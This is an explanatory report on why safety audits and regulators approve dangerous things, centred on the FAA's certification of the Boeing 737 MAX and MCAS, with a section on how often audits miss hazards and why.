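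The maximum civil penalty was $35,000 per violation per day, a small sum next to the cost of running a rig. In 2009 MMS cited 2,298 violations and referred only 87 of them for civil penalties. Most inspectors interviewed said that companies often pressed them to report fewer violations. One inspector cited several violations on his first day on a platform, and before he got back to the office the company had called to complain about his "rude and unprofessional behavior". The government abolished MMS in June 2010 and transferred its work to a new agency.

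## How was the Boeing 737 MAX certified as safe?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, on March 8, 2017. Two of the jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but two of the three FAA offices most concerned did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful. The agency had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing employees acting for the FAA questioned both of the software's main weaknesses before certification but did not tell the agency.

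### Why Boeing added MCAS

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient competitor to the 737. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new plane, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, which left no room for bigger ones in the same position, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

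The MAX's engines changed how the plane flew when its nose was high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. At a high angle of attack, the engines' thrust tended to push the nose up further. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance slacken, although the rules required it to change smoothly.

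Engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so Boeing used software instead. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

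Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, even if the other sensor's reading was normal. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. These were the first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) review of the grounded aircraft.

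Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed flight. In March 2016 Boeing changed it to move the stabilizer further at low speed, because the MAX also had to meet the rules on how a plane behaves near a stall. Air pushes less on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

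The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane hit the sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

Some commentators blamed the airlines, but both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and Boeing had taken MCAS out of the manual where they would have read about it. There is some evidence of poor maintenance at Lion Air, where a mechanic gave investigators photographs that were supposed to show the sensor repair but turned out to show a different plane.

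### The test pilot who took ten seconds

Engineers rate possible failures by their consequences, from minor to catastrophic. The rating for an unwanted MCAS activation depended heavily on how fast the pilots reacted. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume they would react in four seconds.

In 2012 Boeing tried this once in a flight simulator. The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic", because by then he could not stop the plane from going too fast. Most pilots might have been quicker. But test pilots are highly skilled, and if only one pilot in 1,000 were that slow, Boeing would have been very unlikely to find one in a simulator session. The company should at least have tested more pilots before relying on a four-second response.

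Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it. Boeing said no rule required it to share these documents, and the committee agreed that Boeing had no duty to disclose the result.

MCAS would have received closer review if Boeing and the FAA had treated it as a safety-critical system. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged in May 2019 that they should have treated it as one.

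Boeing also worked on the opposite problem, in which MCAS did not activate when the plane needed it. In 2012 engineers sketched a warning light for this. A 2014 email rated such a failure "minor" if the pilots got a warning and "major" if they did not. Boeing decided to use an existing warning light instead of a new one. With a separate light, the Lion Air crew would have known that MCAS existed, though not that it was acting on false data.

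### "An addition to Speed Trim"

Boeing badly wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

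In the spring of 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the new software, MCAS. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, "every new buzzword" meant costs for new manuals and training. If Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact", according to the meeting's minutes. The group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 system that also moved the stabilizer automatically. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

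Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but in early briefings it presented the software as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that this was why FAA engineers did not look at MCAS in detail. Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and called it "new".

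Both accounts could be accurate, since an official who hears a system's name may not learn what it can do. The description was technically defensible, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But the minutes show that Boeing's employees chose that description at least partly to avoid extra scrutiny and training, so the FAA's lack of interest seems unlikely to have been an accident.

### One day in March 2016

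On March 30, 2016, the MAX program's general manager and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Teal later told House investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the program's engineers.

Within hours of Boeing's decision to extend MCAS to low speeds, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who approved the removal did not know about the extension. House investigators could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

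Three FAA offices needed to know about the change:

| FAA office | Its work on the 737 MAX | What it knew about the more powerful MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training, including what the manual should cover | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversight of the certification work delegated to Boeing, including MCAS | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
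| Aircraft Certification Office, Seattle | Flight tests with Boeing's pilots | It knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the other offices |

So Boeing could truthfully have said that people at the FAA knew about the redesign. But the flight-test staff were checking how the plane handled, and someone else was responsible for deciding what pilots needed to learn. No single FAA official oversaw the whole certification.

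Boeing did not update the certification plans after the change or repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of the paperwork. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment would not have allowed an independent reviewer to understand the whole system or how it connected to other systems.

### Questions that stayed inside Boeing

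In December 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures", but Boeing kept MCAS reliant on a single sensor.

In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabilizer in flight. An employee representing the FAA raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far from where it should be. This is roughly what happened to the Lion Air crew.

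Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS, but their colleagues answered only whether the design broke a requirement. Boeing decided that there was "no real requirement violation" and made small adjustments to the system. Nobody told the FAA about these exchanges.

In August 2017, five months after certification, Boeing discovered that the light warning pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. An employee representing the FAA accepted a plan to put off fixing the fault until a software update in 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. Lion Air's manual described the light as if it worked.

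A working light might not have saved the Lion Air flight, because the pilots already had many warnings to deal with. It might have helped more the night before, when the previous crew described the plane's problems to the mechanics.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Under the FAA's older system of delegated authority, the agency appointed the people who checked designs on its behalf and dealt with them directly. In 2005 the FAA published rules for the Organization Designation Authorization, which let a company choose and manage these people itself. By the time of the MAX, Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 employees who did FAA work as "authorized representatives".

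In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (about 32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (about 87%). Delegating this much was not unusual in the industry. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. A high share could be reasonable if the FAA kept the few most dangerous items for itself, but it handed Boeing the safety documents for MCAS, which it had originally kept.

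The FAA's oversight office for Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 62 authorized representatives, and six of the 24 were senior. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some of these staff were new. The inspector general reported in 2015 that FAA oversight of delegated work often found minor issues such as paperwork errors rather than dangers to critical systems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

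Boeing also put managers between its authorized representatives and the FAA's engineers. This was meant to spare the agency too many questions, but it left employees with no easy way to raise concerns with the regulator. A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that people in the old one "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

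Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the November 2016 results to the House committee. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. The true share who perceived pressure may have been higher, because Boeing was asking its own employees and some were probably cautious about complaining. Teal and the program's general manager knew about the survey and told investigators that they did not consider pressure a significant problem.

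In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over pressure on these employees, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept the reply.

At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee counted this among four occasions when representatives working on the MAX failed to pass on important information, though it acknowledged that not all four failures broke FAA rules.

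### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The MAX's rudder cable is the best-documented case. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut the controls, as happened in a 1989 DC-10 crash in Iowa that killed 112 people. In 1997 the FAA accepted the older 737's rudder cable but told Boeing that new engines would require another review of the design.

The MAX had new engines, and FAA specialists were concerned that debris from an engine failure could cut the rudder cable. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply with the safety rules without changing the cable, and at least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree. The FAA convened a review board, which appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the managers' approach fell below the minimum level of safety that the rules required. The board agreed, but senior managers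 closed the issue in Boeing's favor, overruling at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

Another dispute was about the Boeing 787, whose wings had copper foil to protect the fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without some of this foil before the FAA had approved the change. The oversight office rejected the change on February 22, 2019, because its experts thought the fuel would be more likely to ignite. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said Boeing could build what it liked at its own financial risk, as long as it did not deliver unapproved planes. An FAA official suspected that Boeing had built the wings early so that a refusal would look too expensive.

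Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a specialist at the agency had proposed enclosing the Boeing 787's batteries in a steel box. Managers did not back the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who chose not to use a box. After two battery failures in 2013, the FAA required one.

Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule experts, who may want to remove risks that are already tiny. The House committee learned of these cases largely from people who had been overruled, and it described formal dissent as relatively infrequent. But the committee said the managers gave no persuasive rebuttal on the rudder cable, and a manager who overrules 18 colleagues should be able to explain why.

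In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organization that ran from October 2019 to February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure, for instance from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the organization's 7,147 people responded, at a time when the MAX was grounded and the agency was under heavy criticism. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. However, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, so the respondents were not negative on every question.

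None of this explains how MCAS was approved, because the FAA's specialists did not know enough about the software to raise objections that their managers could overrule.

### Was the system broken?

House investigators argued that the crashes of "a compliant airplane" were "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". The FAA denied that its system was broken. In May 2019 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told foreign regulators that US airlines had carried seven billion passengers on 90 million flights in ten years, with one death.

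Elwell's figure is true, but it is weak evidence that the FAA's certification process worked. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who had died on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights in a plane the FAA had certified. Airlines keep planes for decades, so many of those 90 million flights were probably in models that regulators had approved before Boeing began managing its own representatives. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the safety record.

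Three official reviews besides the House investigation examined the certification.

Bahrami chartered an international panel in June 2019, with members from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX and "undue pressures" on Boeing's authorized representatives, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In passages quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the panel said that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through unconnected groups. It thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a special review, which would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

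The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee, an advisory group of aviation and safety experts that Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao created in April 2019, was more favorable to the FAA. It published its *Official Report of the Special Committee* in January 2020. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, the committee concluded that the FAA's process "was followed" and that neither certification nor delegation was broken. The committee made 29 recommendations but opposed any move to "systematically dismantle" the system, a phrase quoted in FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

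The committee did not examine Boeing's internal messages, which were outside its charter, according to MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020). This is a serious limitation because the minutes about Speed Trim and the emails about the single sensor are some of the best evidence of what Boeing knew and chose not to emphasize. A committee that looked only at the formal process could easily have concluded that it was working well.

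The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit came out in February 2021, after Congress had passed a 2020 law to tighten certification. AVweb reported that the auditors found Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that weak guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. For example, the guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old model. The audit report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also expressed doubt that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated work. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

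The reviewers disagree more about what to conclude from the facts than about the facts themselves. If the FAA and Boeing followed the process and the result was a plane that one bad sensor could bring down, this counts against the process, even though having followed it would be a good defense of the individual officials.

Another weakness in the House committee's argument is that two crashes of one model cannot show how often the FAA certifies dangerous planes, since even a very good system will sometimes make a mistake. It is also doubtful that the planes were "compliant". Elwell told the committee that the sensor warning light had to work because it was part of the approved design. The light did not work on most of the MAX planes that Boeing delivered, so those planes did not match what the FAA had certified. The committee also found that MCAS violated Boeing's own requirement that it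 "not interfere with dive recovery".

A stronger argument for the committee's conclusion is that Boeing had no duty to report the ten-second test. This gap in the rules could have affected any aircraft, whether or not it crashed. The international panel and the inspector general, neither of which worked for the House majority, also found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS.

The case against delegation itself is weaker. Boeing's authorized representatives identified the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation, which is more than the FAA's own engineers did. The representatives worked alongside the designers and saw test flight results, and they would have been very useful to the FAA if they had felt free to contact it. Taking the work back from Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had enough experienced engineers to do it, but it had assigned two technical staff to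 the whole 737 program.

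## Do audits usually fail, or are the failures what we remember?

Nobody knows how often unsafe sites pass safety audits. We can't work it out from disasters, because nobody investigates the sites that pass and never have an accident, and nobody can count the accidents that audits prevented. Studies of accident reports and audit findings suggest that auditors often check that a safety system exists without testing whether it works. But an experiment in California, where the regulator chose workplaces at random, found that inspections cut injury rates by about 9%. It is still uncertain whether such checks prevent rare disasters.

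### Why disasters can't give a failure rate

Piper Alpha, Davis-Besse, Peanut Corporation of America, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX are worth studying because reviewers approved something dangerous and investigators later found out. Many other platforms, power plants and factories passed similar checks in the same years without a disaster. Nobody investigated which of them were safe and which were dangerous but lucky.

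Suppose there are 10,000 chemical plants, and 500 of them are dangerous. Each dangerous plant has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year. Auditors visit every plant, and the owners promptly repair any dangerous plant that fails its audit.

| | No audits | Auditors catch 20% of dangerous plants | Auditors catch 90% of dangerous plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants still running | 500 | 400 | 50 |
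| Expected explosions a year | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Explosions prevented a year | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Share of explosions at plants that had passed | Not applicable | 100% | 100% |

Every explosion happens at a plant that had passed its audit, however skilled the auditors are. A newspaper reader would probably conclude from this that the audits were useless, even if they were preventing nine explosions out of ten. The number of explosions depends on the auditors' skill, but judging the audits by that number requires knowing how many explosions there would have been without them.

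Practitioners disagree about whether a major accident means that the audit before it failed. *Internal auditing of process safety*, from the safety consultancy Risktec, reports a survey in which about 30% of respondents said it does. But even very good auditors will miss some dangerous plants, so an accident alone doesn't show that the audit was bad. It is more useful to ask whether the auditors looked at the equipment or practice that failed.

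The warning signs that investigators find also turn up at places that never have an accident. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of safety audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) cites an observation by David Weir, a colleague of the disaster researcher Barry Turner, that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time". Auditors found about 650 overdue maintenance tasks on Transocean's Discoverer Clear Leader and 390 on Deepwater Horizon, but only Deepwater Horizon had a blowout. Both rigs may have been dangerous, but a large backlog can't be a very precise sign of a coming disaster.

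### What data would give a rate

Someone could estimate the rate of false passes by sending a second, much more thorough team to a random sample of sites that had recently passed. The team would need a definition of "dangerous" before it started, and ideally would not know the first auditors' conclusions. The share of these sites it found dangerous would be an estimate of how often a site that passes is dangerous anyway.

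The sample would have to be fairly large. In the worked example that began with 5% of plants being dangerous, a plant that passed still had a 4.1% chance of being dangerous if the auditors were weak and a 0.5% chance if they were good. Among 300 plants that had passed, the second team should find about 12 dangerous ones if the auditors were weak and one or two if they were good. With only 30 plants, it would expect to find about one or none, and couldn't tell weak auditors from good ones.

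To learn what share of dangerous plants the first auditors caught, the second team would also have to visit plants that had failed. If it found 40 dangerous plants among those that passed and 10 among those that failed, the first auditors would have caught 10 out of 50, or 20%.

The second team would also miss some hazards, so the true rate of false passes would probably be higher than its estimate. Its visits would be expensive, and neither the auditors nor the sites would have much reason to welcome them. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat sent second teams to repeat the pollution measurements at the same factories, but safety researchers have mostly had to work from accident reports and audit records.

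### Nine kinds of audit failure

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, read 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators described something that did not happen but could have, such as an audit noticing a hazard in time. From these they worked out what investigators think an ideal audit does, and identified nine ways in which real audits fell short, in four groups. Several cases of false passes fit the groups well:

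| How audits fell short | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| They misjudged how serious a threat was | An auditor noted that Jensen Farms washed its melons without disinfectant, and still gave it 96 out of 100 |
| They did not do enough about known problems that were getting worse | BP's auditors reported overdue maintenance on Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, and many of their recommendations were still open six months later |
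| People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit | Kellogg said that audits of its peanut supplier should cover microbial test results; the auditing firm did not ask for them |
| They neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork, or "failed silently" | FirstEnergy's auditors praised the cleaning of the Davis-Besse reactor head without looking at it |

An audit fails silently when it misses a hazard but gives the organization a high score. Managers then have no reason to look again and may take resources away from the problem. If auditors instead admit in their report that they ran out of time, managers can send them back.

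*Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) advises readers to be suspicious of audit reports that contain only positive findings. This is sensible, but an excellent site would also produce a very positive report. Auditors who know that readers distrust a clean report can also add a trivial finding, such as an expired bottle of eyewash. Reports would be more helpful if they listed which critical equipment the auditors tested and which they did not.

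The study of 44 reports provides a good list of ways audits can fail, but it doesn't show how common those failures are. It started from accidents and collected statements about how audits fell short, so an audit that found a corroded pipe and got it replaced could hardly have appeared in the sample. Investigators also have little reason to mention an audit that made no difference.

### Investigators already know the answer

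"Could have" statements are also weak because investigators write them after learning what went wrong, a problem Le Coze and Dupré discuss as the "retrospective fallacy". They point out that the technical side of an accident seems simple once engineers have explained it. It is easy to understand that gas came up a well and the blowout preventer failed to stop it, but it was much harder to say in advance which of the rig's many parts would matter.

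An auditor with 40 hours on site and 400 items to check has six minutes for each. After an accident, investigators may spend months on the one item that failed, and they often conclude that the auditor could have found the fault. They may well be right, but the auditor could not have given the other 399 items the same attention. It is fairer to ask whether the item deserved priority before anyone knew it would fail.

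Some of the criticism in the main cases does not depend on hindsight, because somebody raised the right issue beforehand. Nestlé's auditors noticed in 2002 that the Blakely peanut plant had no plan for salmonella. In 1986, consultants warned Occidental about a prolonged gas fire. A Boeing employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. It is therefore reasonable to say that other reviewers should have raised these issues too.

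In 2004 French regulators asked Le Coze's institute, which had just investigated an accident, why this kind of investigation wasn't carried out before accidents rather than after. Le Coze and Dupré answer that standard audits look mainly at an organization's formal structure, whereas a good investigation also examines how people work, negotiate and make decisions, which requires engineers, ergonomists and social scientists. Cost is probably also a large part of the answer, since a company would have to pay for such an investigation at every site instead of only at the one that had an accident.

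### Systems that existed but did not work

Investigators of several accidents in the process industries have complained that audits checked whether safety systems existed but not whether they were used or worked. On December 11, 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the vapor exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. In *The process safety audit*, Allford quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which concluded that the audits had focused on whether systems were in place and "did not check whether they were being used or were effective". An auditor working this way could have confirmed that the tank had a switch without learning that it did not work.

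In an even clearer American case, about 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped at an insecticide plant in November 2014 and killed four workers. External auditors had visited in 2007 and, according to Gyenes, found the plant's gas detection system "to be in conformance simply because it existed". But the plant had set the alarms above the recommended exposure limit, and the system did not pass warnings on to the workers. The detectors were in alarm during the accident but did not alert anyone to the release early on.

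Between 2007 and the accident, the plant had one third-party audit and six self-audits, and none identified or effectively corrected its serious safety problems. The external auditors had little time, but the plant's own compliance audits between 2012 and 2014 lasted five times as long and did no better; extra time doesn't help much if auditors spend it confirming that more things exist.

After the Texas City explosion, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel made a similar criticism of BP's audits, adding that they did not compare sites with the best practice in the industry. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries, not only the one that exploded, so its finding is less vulnerable to selection bias and suggests that weak auditing was normal across the company. The other four refineries had the same style of audit but no such explosion, so the audits alone can't explain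 the disaster.

Reviewers did find serious problems at Texas City, and Gyenes describes more of their findings. The refinery had more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. From 1994 to 2004, it had eight serious incidents involving blowdown drums, the type of vessel that overflowed in 2005, and did not report or investigate them effectively. External auditors criticized its incident investigations in 2003 and again in 2004. A few months before the explosion, an internal report warned that safety was not a priority and that people might die within 12 to 18 months.

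It is hard to know how alarming 80 releases were without the figures for refineries that did not explode. The internal report is stronger evidence because it predates the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced it. But other companies may have received equally grim reports that nobody published because no disaster followed.

The European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, surveyed its members about their audits, and all who replied were large multinationals. Allford reports that every one of them used observation as well as documents, and all but one interviewed staff. But two-thirds covered process safety within general audits of safety, health and environment, where it had to compete with other subjects for the auditors' time. The Texas City explosion happened during a plant startup, the kind of infrequent, high-risk work that Allford says auditors rarely get to see.

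### What auditors ask companies to fix

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae published a companion study in 2024, *Audit masquerade*, that started from audits instead of accidents. They assessed how closely each of 327 corrective actions was connected to the hazard that the audit question was about. Only about 16% were strongly connected, according to *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?* by TapRooT, a company that sells audit training and found the figure in a LinkedIn post.

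Suppose auditors check whether workers on a roof are safe from falling. Installing a guardrail would be strongly connected to that hazard and adding a missing signature to the roof-work procedure only weakly, but each would count as one completed corrective action. Hutchinson said in an interview on the podcast The Safety of Work that some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to exploring day-to-day work and operational risk.

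Because this evidence doesn't depend on a disaster, it is more useful than accident reports for judging ordinary audits. But it covers only faults that auditors noticed, so it doesn't show how many hazards they missed. The 16% also depends on the threshold the researchers chose for a strong connection. Some administrative corrections are valuable. On Piper Alpha, the fatal weakness was partly in the paperwork, and an auditor who got the crew to cross-reference its permits might have prevented the fire.

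Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, studied audits of workplace health and safety in Australia. Allford summarizes the weaknesses they identified:

- **Paperwork for its own sake.** An organization produces documents to satisfy the auditor, and nobody uses them to make the work safer.
- **Scoring.** A single score hides the difference between a trivial fault and a dangerous one. Allford adds that staff bonuses may depend on it, so people argue about the number instead of learning from the audit.
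- **Auditors who lack independence or competence.** They may not want to find a problem, or may not recognize one.

These categories overlap with those from the 44 accident reports, but the overlap isn't strong confirmation because most people who write about audits have read about the same disasters. Rae also co-wrote the earlier paper on probative blindness, so his two studies with Hutchinson are not entirely independent of it.

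National death rates offer an indirect way to judge audits without relying on a few disasters. Wassenaar's *Twice as likely to die* (2024) considers why New Zealand workers were about twice as likely to die at work as Australians between 2016 and 2022, and seven times as likely as workers in the UK. New Zealand had begun requiring directors to verify that their companies were managing safety, which directors often do by commissioning audits. Wassenaar suggests that weak auditing may be one reason results did not improve.

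The comparison can't really support this. New Zealand based its law partly on Australia's, and the countries have different mixes of industry. The figures also begin in 2016, after the law passed, so they don't show the death rate before it. New Zealand's rate fell from about 24 deaths per million people of working age in 2016 to 18 in 2022, with a jump in 2019, when a volcano erupted during a tourist visit and killed 22 people. Audits might have contributed to the fall or had no effect on it.

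### Inspections that reduced injuries

Many people who work with audits think they help. A large majority of respondents to Risktec's survey believed that audits offer more than supported self-assessment, because auditors can uncover major hazards unknown to the site. Gelderen (2017) found that hospital boards considered internal audits effective for patient safety. Interviews and site visits let the auditors pick up "soft signals" such as poor communication or an unsafe culture, but the boards complained that the written reports left these out. Both findings are about opinions, and a falsely reassured board might be just as satisfied.

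Comparing accident rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces would be more objective, but a simple comparison can mislead. Regulators often visit a workplace because of a complaint or an accident, so the places they inspect tend to be more dangerous to begin with. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year also tends to improve the next year whether or not an inspector comes.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, had chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but did not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs fell by 26%.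 The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

A workplace that would have had 100 injuries would have about 91 after an inspection, which is a worthwhile benefit from one visit. Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, this is much better evidence of what inspections do than any collection of disasters. A company might respond to an inspection by discouraging workers from reporting minor injuries, but this would not easily explain the larger fall in injury costs, since serious injuries are expensive and hard to hide.

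The result comes from government inspections and may not apply to private audits. Cal/OSHA can fine a company and order it to fix a hazard, while a private auditor who finds the same hazard may only be able to recommend a change. The experiment also measured injuries, not how many hazards the inspectors caught. They might have missed most hazards and still reduced injuries by getting a few common ones fixed, or by making managers more careful.

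When asked on the podcast whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends." That seems about right, since the California experiment shows that an outside check can make a workplace safer, while the accident reports show that serious hazards can remain after one.

### Why fewer injuries may not mean fewer disasters

Many safety managers have assumed that preventing minor accidents will also prevent major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who argued in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If all of these had the same causes, cutting minor injuries by 9% would cut major ones by about as much.

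This is more plausible for falls than for explosions, which share few causes with everyday injuries. The stuck gauge at Buncefield, for example, was not causing frequent minor injuries that an inspector could have noticed and reduced.

An inspection could reduce injuries while making an explosion more likely, for instance if managers paid for new handrails by postponing work on relief valves. It might also reduce both risks by making managers take all hazards more seriously. The California results are consistent with either effect.

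This would be hard to settle even with a larger version of the same experiment. If 1 workplace in 1,000 has a major accident each year, 409 workplaces would have about two major accidents over five years. Even if inspections halved that number, nobody could distinguish the effect from luck. Detecting it would take roughly 50,000 workplace-years in each group, with about 50 major accidents expected without inspections and 25 with them. A group of 409 workplaces would need about 120 years to accumulate that much data.

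Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing the barriers that prevent disasters, such as relief valves, alarms and shutdown systems, than by waiting for disasters. Wilkinson argues in a paper on active monitoring that people can identify failed or failing barriers even when they can't predict accidents, and suggests regarding these barriers as "accidents in the making". An experiment could assign audits to sites at random and then test, say, 20 relief valves at every site a year later. If more valves opened properly at the audited sites, that would be good evidence that audits reduce the risk of a disaster.

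## Why do reviewers accept a false picture?

People often blame false passes on auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them, and incentives do matter a lot. When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how factories' pollution auditors got their work and pay, false reports that a factory was within the legal limit fell by about 80%. But payment can't be the whole explanation, because the inspectors who missed the hazards on Piper Alpha and at Davis-Besse worked for the government. In all five cases, someone noticed a serious problem that no one was required to fix.

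### Six explanations

| Explanation | Fits well | Fits partly | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited party pays | None | Peanut Corporation, Deepwater Horizon, 737 MAX | Piper Alpha, Davis-Besse |
| The reviewer checks paperwork instead of the hazard | Davis-Besse | Peanut Corporation, Deepwater Horizon, 737 MAX | Piper Alpha |
| The reviewer depends on the company for facts and expertise | Davis-Besse, 737 MAX | Peanut Corporation, Deepwater Horizon | Piper Alpha |
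| Stopping work needs proof, but letting it continue does not | Davis-Besse | Deepwater Horizon, 737 MAX | Piper Alpha, Peanut Corporation |
| A good record lowers scrutiny | Davis-Besse | Peanut Corporation, 737 MAX | Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon |
| Someone found the fault, but nobody had to act | All five | | |

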